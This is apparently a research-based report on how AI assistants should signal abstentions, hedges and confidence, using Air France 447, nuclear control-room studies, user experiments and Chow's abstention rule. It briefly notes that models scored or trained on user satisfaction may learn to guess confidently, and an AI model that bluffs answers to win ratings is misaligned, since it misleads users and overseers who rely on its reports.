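### A warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning could be silent for two quite different reasons.

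| What the computers measured under alternate law | Stall warning | What this meant |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack below the limit | Silent | The aircraft was not close to a stall |
| Angle of attack above the limit, with at least one speed reading of 60 knots or more | Sounding | The aircraft was close to a stall or in one |
| All three speed readings below 60 knots | Silent | The computers couldn't tell |

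The designers had a sensible reason for the rule in the last row. Angle-of-attack sensors need enough air flowing past them, and without the rule they could set off false warnings at very low speeds. But the rule also made an unknown angle of attack look and sound the same to pilots as a safe one.

The warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots.

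To recover from a stall, pilots have to lower the nose. When the pilot flying did so, the speed readings rose, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as valid again, and the stall warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. To someone who didn't know about the 60-knot rule, raising the nose would have seemed to fix a problem that lowering it had caused.

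This rule probably didn't cause the crash by itself. BEA considers it was doubtless already too late to regain control when the captain came back. But the rule had also cut short the first warnings, seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots may have dismissed these as false. BEA lists several other possible reasons the crew didn't act, including another alert that sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and a common belief that this aircraft couldn't stall. All of these remain hypotheses because recorders can't show what the pilots were thinking.

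The crew's reaction was typical, however. In earlier incidents when A330s and similar aircraft lost their speed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. This suggests a problem with the design or the training rather than with this crew.

The flight director, a set of green bars in the middle of each pilot's main screen that show which way to steer, added to the confusion. The bars disappeared when the computers lost valid speeds and came back on their own when conditions allowed, whereas the pilots would have had to press a button to restart the autopilot. When the bars returned, they no longer guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude but toward a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and only a separate mode indicator showed the change. BEA thinks the bars' reappearance made them more believable because it implied that their guidance was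 valid. It recommended a review of whether pilots should have to switch the bars back on themselves.

An AI assistant could create a similar impression. Suppose it loses access to a company's live records, declines questions about them for ten minutes, and then starts answering from last month's copy. Its users might take the new answers as proof that it has access to the live records again.

### Missing readings and false ones

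Nuclear power stations are replacing dials and switches with computer screens, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge whether operators can cope when the computers partly fail. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), written mainly by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reviews experiments and incidents and proposes rules for displays. It updates a 2010 draft, so much of the evidence is old.

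In one incident, a control room's main alarm panel locked up, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Then one of them saw an alarm come out on a separate printer and realised that the matching light on the panel hadn't come on. A particular keyboard entry could lock the panel if a switch was in the wrong position. The operators had no procedure for losing their alarms and hadn't been trained to check that the panel was working, so until they saw the printout they had good reason to think a quiet panel meant nothing was wrong.

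A frozen screen can be worse than a blank one, because people can at least tell from a blank screen that the readings are missing. At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating the displays. The operators adjusted some valves, saw no change and kept going until the valves were fully open or fully closed. This made the original problem worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

An experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway compared missing readings with wrong ones. Two crews of power station operators each handled five simulated accidents. In one, all the instruments worked. In the other four, some readings were missing or wrong, and the level of degradation was medium or high. The crews noticed the faults in most of these accidents, but the faults usually confused them at first and slowed them down. The crews trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when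 they were missing.

This is about the closest thing in process control research to a comparison between declining and giving a wrong answer, and it supports declining. But two crews are too few for statistical analysis, and the finding is about the trust operators reported, not how they used the readings.

The crews usually found faults when one operator pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they did something that should have changed the reading, such as opening a valve, and saw that it stayed the same. An overseer could similarly test an assistant by asking it a question with a known answer, though this would only show whether it was working at all.

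### Readings that depend on each other

Comparing readings helps only if they come from separate sources. Brookhaven's researchers give the example of a water tank whose display shows the level, the flow in and the flow out. Suppose 10 litres a minute flow in and 10 flow out, but a faulty level sensor shows the tank gaining 2 litres a minute. If the display calculates the inflow from the other two readings, it shows 12 litres a minute. All three numbers then agree, and the operator concludes that too much water is coming in. If a separate sensor measures the inflow, the display shows 10 litres coming in, 10 going out and a rising level, which is impossible, so the operator knows that a reading is wrong.

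Reising and Sanderson tested the idea on 44 students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to say whether a fault lay in the plant or in a sensor. The students used either a conventional diagram or a graphic display designed to show how the readings relate to each other, with either a full or minimal set of sensors. Those with the graphic display and the full set did best, while those with the same display and the minimal set did worst. In every condition except the best one, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. The students had little experience and the plant was very simple, so professional operators might do better.

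An assistant's answer can have the same weakness. If the assistant misreads a contract clause and bases both its conclusion and its explanation on that misreading, the explanation will fit the conclusion. The overseer can get independent evidence from the clause itself, but not from the explanation.

A single missing reading can also make working ones unusable. Moray and colleagues tested a display that joined the values from 35 sensors into one curve, so that an operator could recognise the state of a nuclear plant from its shape. When one sensor failed, the whole curve became distorted and very hard to interpret. On ordinary gauges, an operator who lost one reading could still use the other 34. Similarly, an assistant that can't establish one figure in a financial summary could mark the gap and leave the rest usable, or decline the whole request. It could also build the doubtful figure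 into every total, which would make all the totals doubtful, much as the failed sensor distorted the whole curve.

### Showing confidence as it changes

The experiments so far concern readings that are either present or missing, but a system can also show how much to trust each piece of advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that detected ice on the aircraft and advised how to handle it. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

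The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence available on displays for imperfect aids, because the pilots were experienced professionals doing a realistic task and the main result measures their behavior rather than their feelings.

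An overall accuracy figure is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 requests, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 requests and a 57.5% chance on each of the other 40 (57 + 23 = 80). An overseer who knows only the 80% figure has no reason to treat the two groups differently. One who sees the confidence for each request could accept the 60 answers and decide the other 40 themselves. If they are right on 70% of those, the total rises to 85 (57 + 28). Results from the earlier experiments on rifle-mounted aids also supported showing reliability with each identification.

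McGuirl and Sarter's experiment doesn't show whether an assistant should withhold its least certain advice or display it with a low score. In the wildlife experiment, people often followed the AI's wrong predictions on pictures where it had abstained, but those predictions came without a confidence score. The pilots could also soon see whether their response to the ice was working. Low-confidence advice may therefore be safer when people can try it and then adjust than when they have to make one final judgement.

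### Whether gaps keep people alert

Some people might hope that declines remind overseers that the assistant is fallible and keep them in the habit of thinking for themselves. Research on this idea concerns complacency, which in this field means checking an automated system too little because it seems to work well.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Among people who had other tasks to do at the same time, those working with the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently with either kind.

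Whether the overseer has other work matters a great deal here. An overseer who only checks an assistant's answers might stay alert without any gaps, but one who checks them between phone calls, which is probably more common, might not.

It's less clear that declines would have the same effect as varying reliability. The automation in the experiment gave no sign when it failed, so people had to find the failures themselves, whereas a decline is a failure they can see. Seeing one might make people more careful, but it might also lead them to believe that the assistant catches its own mistakes. An assistant that declined a steady 25% of requests would also be quite predictable, which is closer to the experiment's constant-reliability condition. No experiment described so far measures whether people check an AI's answers more carefully after it has declined.

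In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a more direct remedy. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, and initially missed many of the automation's failures. Some then took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group detected significantly more failures than participants who had used it throughout.

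An employer could copy this by having an assistant deliberately decline some requests that it could answer well. The resulting loss is easy to estimate. In the earlier example, 69 of the assistant's 75 answers are right. If the overseer catches and corrects 2 of the 6 wrong ones and never rejects a right one, 71 requests end with a right answer.

Now the assistant withholds five of those 75 answers at random, and the overseer gets 80% of them, or four, right. The remaining 70 answers include, on average, 64.4 right ones and 5.6 wrong ones. To reach 71 correct decisions again, the overseer has to correct 2.6 of the 5.6 wrong answers, since 4 + 64.4 + 2.6 = 71. Their detection rate would have to rise from 33% to about 46%, and they would still have spent extra time on five more cases.

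The 1996 experiment doesn't show that scattered declines would produce a gain of that size, though such a gain may be possible. Its participants did ten minutes of uninterrupted manual work. Handling a morning's batch of claims without the assistant would be closer to what the researchers tested, and the assistant could then decline only when there was a reason to.

### Losing the skill to take over

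Manual work also preserves skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. The work left to them may then demand more skill than before, because they have to take over when something unusual has happened.

The pilots of Air France 447 had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, and both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise showed inconsistent speeds without the many messages that appeared during the accident. Their stall training had been at low altitude, in sessions where they expected the warning. Nobody had trained them to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies and there is much less room for error. BEA recommended regular practice in handling high-altitude stalls and training that surprises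 pilots.

Hours spent working with an assistant may be just as poor a guide to how well a person can manage without it. The claims handler in the earlier example decided alone on 13 of 50 requests an hour. If the assistant improves and abstains on only 1%, the handler will decide one request alone every two hours, often one of the hardest. They will get almost no practice on ordinary claims, from which they would normally learn what a sound claim looks like.

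The NRC review cites research in which people had more trouble recovering when highly automated systems failed than when less automated ones did. In the same research, training in manual work significantly improved recovery, which is some evidence that practice helps.

Teams can also lose the ability to take over. In one study, control room crews used software that guided them through emergency procedures, fetched the data for each step and kept their place. With it, one or two people could do work that had taken three. When the software failed during a simulated emergency, the crews went back to using paper and three people, and they managed well. But they were new to the software and had used paper for years. The Brookhaven researchers warn that switching back could be much harder for crews used to the software. An office that has cut its staff because an assistant answers 95% of requests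 would have a similar problem if a new type of case lowered that figure to 70%.

Most office work allows time to think. Someone whose assistant declines to summarise a contract can usually read it that afternoon, while the co-pilots had less than a minute between losing the autopilot and the start of the continuous stall warning. When an agent stops halfway through a task, the user's situation is closer to that of the co-pilots. In the earlier flight-booking example, the traveller needs to know straight away that the agent has cancelled the old flight but not booked a new one.

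### Display rules for an assistant that declines

In its guidelines on degraded systems, the NRC asks designers to label each reading "valid" if it passed a check, "invalid" if it failed and "unvalidated" if no check was possible. Operators may still find an unvalidated reading useful, as long as they know it hasn't been checked. The NRC also asks for a sign that the display itself is working, which can be as simple as a running clock. It based these rules on existing standards, research and incidents, and had outside experts review them. This is a reasonable way to write safety rules, but it doesn't show how much each rule improves operators' decisions.

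The table applies the evidence to AI assistants. A rule marked "inferred" is drawn from an accident, an incident or a different kind of system, and none of the experiments described here tested it on an assistant that declines to answer.

| Display rule | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use different signs for "checked and found nothing wrong", "could not judge" and "not running" | The stall warning on Air France 447; the locked alarm panel | Inferred |
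| Show how likely each answer is to be right, as well as the average | McGuirl and Sarter; rifle-mounted aids | Tested on pilots and in military experiments; inferred for assistants that decline |
| Remove an answer that is out of date or has failed a check | The chemical plant; the Halden crews | Inferred; the Halden comparison measured trust in only two crews |
| Show why the assistant declined, as well as which functions it has lost | The missing message about airspeed on Air France 447 | Inferred |
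| Mark which facts come straight from a source and which the assistant worked out | The tank display | Separate sensors tested on students; marking the facts inferred |
| When one part of an answer is missing, keep the sound parts usable | The curve with 35 sensors | Inferred |
| Show when a lost function returns, and ask the user to confirm if its settings have changed | The flight director on Air France 447 | Inferred |
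| When an agent stops, show what it has already done and what remains | The flight booking; the NRC guideline on moving to backup systems | Inferred |

The first rule would be easy to apply in the German screening software. A separate sign for withheld alerts would defeat the purpose of withholding them, which is to let radiologists judge the images for themselves first. But the software could still mark any examination it had failed to process at all.

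Following every rule at once could overwhelm people. On Air France 447, messages replaced each other quickly on the screen, and one pilot spent valuable seconds reading them aloud while the aircraft climbed. None of the messages helped him find the cause of the problem. To avoid this kind of overload, the NRC guidelines put the overall status on a top-level display and the details on lower ones. For an assistant, this could mean one clear mark that it has given no answer, with the reason beside it and the confidence scores and sources available with a click.

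## Wording a decline so that people keep using the assistant

Designers have to choose what an assistant displays when it has no reliable answer. Suppose a shop worker asks whether a phone's warranty covers water damage, and the assistant has only weak grounds for an answer. The designers could use one or more of these responses.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare decline | "I'm unable to answer that question." |
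| Decline with a reason | "I'm unable to answer because the documents conflict." |
| Partial answer | "The warranty lasts two years, but I can't tell whether it covers water damage." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but it seems to cover water damage." |
| Answer with a confidence score | "Yes, it covers water damage. Confidence: low." |
| Referral | "The warranty desk can tell you." |

Designers can often use hedged answers or confidence scores instead of declines. Most research on declines measures how people feel about a message, and much of it concerns refusals rather than abstentions. The experiments on hedges and confidence scores also record what people decided.

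### Giving a reason

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge different styles of denial. They considered both requests that an assistant can't fulfil for technical reasons and requests that a policy forbids, so their work bears on abstentions as well as refusals. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on how assistants word refusals, people often found brief denials more frustrating than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. They also found brief denials less useful, appropriate and relevant.

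The experiment by Nahar and colleagues dealt only with abstentions. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question". For others, the message added that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each message from 1 to 5.

| Average satisfaction with an abstention | Two abstentions in 18 responses | Four abstentions in 18 responses |
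|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for declining clearly helped when the assistant rarely declined, but the gain was smaller and not statistically significant when it declined often. Nahar and colleagues conclude that giving reasons can't make up for frequent declines.

The difference between the groups is suspiciously large, though. Participants rated each message as soon as they saw it, so they couldn't have known at the first or second abstention that more were coming. If the first two had also averaged 1.91 in the four-abstention group, the last two would have had to average 0.91, which is below the lowest possible rating. Chance may have exaggerated the difference. Repetition may also have lowered the ratings in the four-abstention group, because people there saw each stock reason twice rather than once.

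The researchers assigned the reasons at random, which was fine for an experiment but would be harmful in a real product. A worker who reads that the documents conflict may spend ten minutes comparing them, which is wasted time if the assistant found nothing.

### Giving part of the answer

The evidence on partial answers comes from research on refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each judge eight chatbot responses to requests on sensitive topics. Participants imagined a harmless or harmful motive for each request. For example, one request was for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to adapt into something offensive. The chatbot either complied fully or declined in one of four ways: it refused flatly, gave a reason, suggested related information, or gave general information without useful details.

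People liked full compliance best, and the imagined motive made very little difference to their ratings. Flat refusals lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other response. Responses that gave general information lowered them less than half as much. Refusals that gave a reason or redirected the user fell in between, with reasons doing slightly better, especially on transparency.

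A designer shouldn't copy the winning style for abstentions. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without stating that the chatbot is refusing. That may be a tactful way to withhold something harmful, but a shop worker who gets a few general sentences about warranties might not notice that the assistant never answered, and might take the sentences as a yes. A partial answer that states what is missing would avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't include one.

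### Hedging the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged answers on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

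| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement, confidence and wish to use the system, and raised their accuracy, compared with when the AI never hedged. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. People may have read the two forms differently. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones.

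Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges still improved users' accuracy because they made users more cautious, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. With an AI that was nearly always right, the same caution could lower accuracy.

The results also allow a rough comparison between hedging and declining, if the group without AI stands in for people whose assistant declined.

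| Share of final answers that were right | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People who saw a hedged answer did 11.3 percentage points better than people with no AI when the AI was right, and 12.7 points worse when it was wrong. A hedge therefore beats a decline if the answer has more than about a 53% chance of being right (12.7 / (11.3 + 12.7)). By the same method, a plain answer beats a hedged one above about 74%. On these figures, the assistant would decline when the chance of being right is below about 53%, hedge when it is between 53% and 74%, and answer plainly when it is higher.

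Those cut-offs are too fragile to build into a product. With the impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives no range in which hedging is best. The figures also come from an exploratory analysis. The people without AI had expected to find the answers themselves, and they searched the internet for 93% of questions, compared with 19% to 27% in the groups with AI. Someone used to getting answers from an assistant might search less diligently when it declines. Still, the calculation shows why a hedge makes more sense when an answer is fairly likely to be right than when it has only an even chance.

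Hedges could also make the unhedged answers look as if they had been checked, like the unlabelled headlines in the research on false news. Agreement with unhedged answers was 79.5% in the first-person group and 84.7% in the impersonal group, compared with 80.9% among people who never saw a hedge. The higher rate in the impersonal group might reflect such an effect, but Kim and colleagues didn't test the difference between that group and people who saw no hedges.

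### Showing a confidence score

An accurate confidence score gives people more detail than a hedge. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI's scripted advice was right on ten puzzles.

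The labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, which here meant high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. They were badly calibrated on seven, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

| | Well-calibrated labels | Badly calibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
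| Odds of giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The odds in the last two rows compare the harmful response with the helpful one, so a value of 1 means both were equally common. The value of 6.29 means that people with a wrong answer usually kept it when the AI gave the right one with low confidence.

Participants also rated well-calibrated advice as slightly more useful. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit. A simpler explanation for most of the results is that people followed advice labelled "high" and ignored advice labelled "low", which works well only when the labels are accurate. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

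A low-confidence label had much the same effect as a decline, since most people went back to their own answer. But people still followed some wrong advice (odds of 0.14). Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, likewise found that suggestions on ambiguous items carry a high risk of swaying people without their noticing, even towards wrong answers. These results, like those of the wildlife experiment, favour withholding an answer that is probably wrong, at least when people can't easily check it.

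Showing confidence scores instead of declining doesn't avoid the problem of poor calibration, because both rely on the same confidence estimates. On the seven badly calibrated puzzles, an assistant that declined whenever its confidence was low would have withheld every right answer and shown every wrong one.

Users can misread even an accurate confidence score if its scale is unclear. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people interpret percentages differently. They noted that earlier researchers had counted 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. A label such as "high (right about 9 times in 10)" would give users both a word and a number, though the experiment didn't test this.

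### When people stop using an assistant

People can stop using an AI even when it never declines to answer. The radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) gave up on one because weighing its advice took too much effort, so better-worded declines would not have helped them. Their experience is a reason to be careful about adding reasons, scores or hedges, because each gives a busy reader more to assess.

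A person whose assistant declines to answer might rephrase the question, try another tool for that question, or stop using the assistant altogether. None of the studies described here measures how often each happens. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23.0% of the others.

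Searching after getting an uncertain answer to a medical question is usually good. It becomes disuse only if people stop coming back to the assistant. People in that group were less inclined to use the system, which suggests that some might stop. But impersonal hedges didn't have this effect, so people don't seem to object to every expression of uncertainty.

People's reactions may also build up over a conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on refusals in mental health support, treats a refusal as part of the whole interaction rather than a single message. Someone who has spent half an hour explaining a problem has more to lose from a decline than someone who has typed one question.

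Referrals have the least supporting evidence, because none of these experiments tested sending people to a named person or department. A referral should work better when the other person is easy to reach, but availability may not be enough. The computer science students mentioned earlier avoided asking even teaching assistants they trusted.

### The dispute over public tolerance

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that wrong answers are worse than abstentions and that developers should stop scoring models in ways that reward guessing. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, replied that the public would not put up with the result. A *Science* news story, reposted on Slashdot by sciencehabit as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, quotes Xing as saying that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product". Science Norway's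 *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports Xing's estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that a chatbot might begin about a third of its responses with "I don't know". Users accustomed to confident answers would then leave quickly.

Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, partly disagreed. Velldal, who would prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know, told Science Norway that people want clear answers but not wrong ones. But Velldal thought a model that declined too often out of caution would be of little use. The two researchers therefore differ mainly over how many declines people would accept, and neither offered data on users who had left.

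OpenAI reported that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions, and answered 26% incorrectly. An older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% and answered 75% incorrectly. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, at 22% and 24% respectively.

These rates don't predict how often someone would see "I don't know" in everyday use. Many people ask a chatbot to rewrite an email or plan a meal, tasks with no single fact to get wrong. Velldal similarly said it is hard to see how an "I don't know" option would work for essays and summaries. Xing could be right about how people would react to declines on a third of their requests, even if a well-designed chatbot would rarely decline that often.

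The experiments give each side some support. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, people were less satisfied with abstentions than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 when the AI never abstained and 3.21 when it abstained twice and gave reasons, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Xing would predict this result. Nahar and colleagues point out that training a model on users' satisfaction ratings could teach it to guess.

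But abstentions didn't lower people's overall opinion of the system, a measure that included whether they intended to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work that also found people rated a system that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction. People may dislike a decline without thinking worse of the assistant.

Some users are probably less tolerant of declines than these averages suggest. Nahar and colleagues measured how strongly participants disliked uncertainty, using statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Those who strongly disliked it rated the AI that never abstained 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the AIs that did. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones. The people most likely to leave for a chatbot that always answers may therefore be among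 those it misleads most easily.

The evidence gives little reason to expect users to leave en masse when an assistant declines up to about a fifth of requests. It doesn't show what would happen at a third, because Nahar and colleagues tested no rate above 22%. Their participants were also paid to finish, had no personal need for the answers and had no rival chatbot open. People who can switch easily may be less patient, while employees whose company provides only one assistant may have to keep using it.

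### Three messages compared

The shop worker's question about water damage shows how these findings apply to particular wordings. The first is the bare message from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues:

> "I'm unable to answer that question."

A brief denial is the weakest of the three wordings. People rated it about 1.2 out of 5, and Wester and colleagues found that brief denials frustrate people. It also leaves the worker unsure whether a rule forbids the answer, the documents are unclear or the system has a fault, so the worker can't tell what to do next.

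> "I'm not sure, but it seems that the warranty covers water damage."

This hedged answer would suit a moderately confident assistant if the worker can check the warranty before promising anything to a customer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with 73.4% of answers that had a first-person hedge, so many workers would probably tell the customer "yes" without checking. The assistant should decline if it is about as likely to be wrong as right, or if a mistaken promise would be expensive.

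> "I can't tell whether the warranty covers water damage. The 2025 booklet includes it, but a notice from March 2026 excludes it for some models. The warranty desk can check the model number."

In this message, the assistant openly declines, gives a specific reason, provides the useful facts and refers the worker to someone who can settle the matter. The research on reasons supports this approach. The research on partial answers supports it less directly, because it studied refusals. The message includes "it could be either" because the clinicians described earlier leaned towards "no" after a decline, although nobody has tested whether repeating such a reminder in every message prevents this. The wording works only if the documents really do conflict and someone at the warranty desk answers the phone.

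## Setting the abstention threshold with human behaviour counted

Someone has to decide how sure an assistant must be before it answers. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the standard rule, which weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none. The rule treats the harm of declining as fixed. When a person takes over each declined request, that harm depends on what the person does, which may change as the assistant declines more often.

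### Chow's rule

Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer and *d* the cost of a decline, and suppose a right answer costs nothing. If the assistant's chance of being right is *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average and declining costs *d*. Answering is at least as good when (1 − *p*) × *L* is no more than *d*, which means:

*p* ≥ 1 − *d*/*L*

Suppose a wrong answer about a warranty costs a shop £40 and a decline costs £4 of a worker's time. The assistant should answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 4/40, or 90%. If each decline costs £20, the threshold falls to 50%. If a decline costs as much as a wrong answer, the assistant should always answer.

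The two costs can be hard to compare, such as when one is harm to a patient and the other is a doctor's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes two methods that avoid the comparison. A designer can set the highest acceptable error rate on answered items and have the assistant answer as many requests as it can within that limit, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with image classifiers. Or the designer can set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, with a single cut-off for the expected cost of answering. All three methods therefore decline requests in the same order and differ only in how many they decline.

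### The rule as a scoring system

OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate applies the same idea to marking tests. Each question comes with a stated confidence level, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

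| Confidence level | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

This is Chow's rule in different units. A decline scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*) = 1/(1 − *t*) points less. *d*/*L* is therefore 1 − *t*, and Chow's threshold is *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, and the threshold is again *t*.

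The scoring system rewards a model for respecting a threshold but doesn't determine what the threshold should be. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. According to the 2025 paper, matching penalties to real harm is impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Test designers can therefore reasonably pick round numbers, but an employer who knows the task and the staff can do better by estimating the real consequences of a decline.

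### What a decline costs when a person takes over

Suppose the person who takes over a declined request gets it wrong with probability *h* and spends time worth *w*. The cost of the decline is then *h* × *L* + *w*, and Chow's rule becomes:

*p* ≥ 1 − *h* − *w*/*L*

If time doesn't matter, the assistant should answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as the person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the same rule for systems trained to choose between their own answer and a human expert's, except that ties go to the expert. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model that can stop partway through working out an answer. The model abstains when its chance of success falls below the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model.

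The threshold must use the person's error rate on the request in question. If time is ignored, an error rate of 10% on ordinary requests gives a threshold of 90%, but a rate of 35% on hard ones gives 65%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a form of Chow's rule that allows for this by letting the penalty for declining differ from case to case.

People also reject some of the answers they get. If they accept a share *a* of the answers, whether right or wrong, and decide the rest themselves, each answered request produces *a* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*) × *h* errors on average, compared with *h* for each declined request. Answering therefore produces fewer errors whenever the assistant's error rate is below the person's, whatever the value of *a*. The acceptance rate doesn't move the threshold by itself, but it does change the benefit of setting the threshold well, so people who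 reject half the answers get half the benefit.

But if declining more requests makes people reject more of the answers they do get, a designer can't consider each request separately when deciding whether to answer it. The designer has to compare the total errors under each possible abstention rate.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An assistant receives 1,000 requests, and people accept 90% of its answers and decide the rest themselves.

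| | Requests | Assistant is right | People err when deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 98% | 10% |
| Medium | 250 | 85% | 20% |
| Hard | 150 | 55% | 35% |

If the assistant answers everything, a hard request goes wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 44%, which gives 66 errors in 150 requests. If it declines them all, people get 35% wrong, or 52.5. The same calculation for the other groups gives these totals:

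| | Abstention rate | Errors on easy requests | Errors on medium requests | Errors on hard requests | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 16.8 | 38.8 | 66.0 | about 122 |
| Decline the hard requests | 15% | 16.8 | 38.8 | 52.5 | about 108 |
| Decline the medium and hard requests | 40% | 16.8 | 50.0 | 52.5 | about 119 |
| Decline the hard requests, but people's behaviour changes | 15% | 26.4 | 41.3 | 60.0 | about 128 |

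Declining the hard requests is the best policy if people's behaviour stays the same. The precision of declines is only 45%, but declining still helps because people do better than the assistant on these requests. Declining the medium requests as well removes most of the benefit, because the assistant does better than people on those.

In the last row, declining the hard requests also lowers acceptance from 90% to 70% and raises people's error rate on declined requests from 35% to 40%. Total errors are now higher than if the assistant had never declined. Almost half of the 19.6 extra errors are on easy requests, where people reject answers that are nearly always right and get 10% of the decisions wrong.

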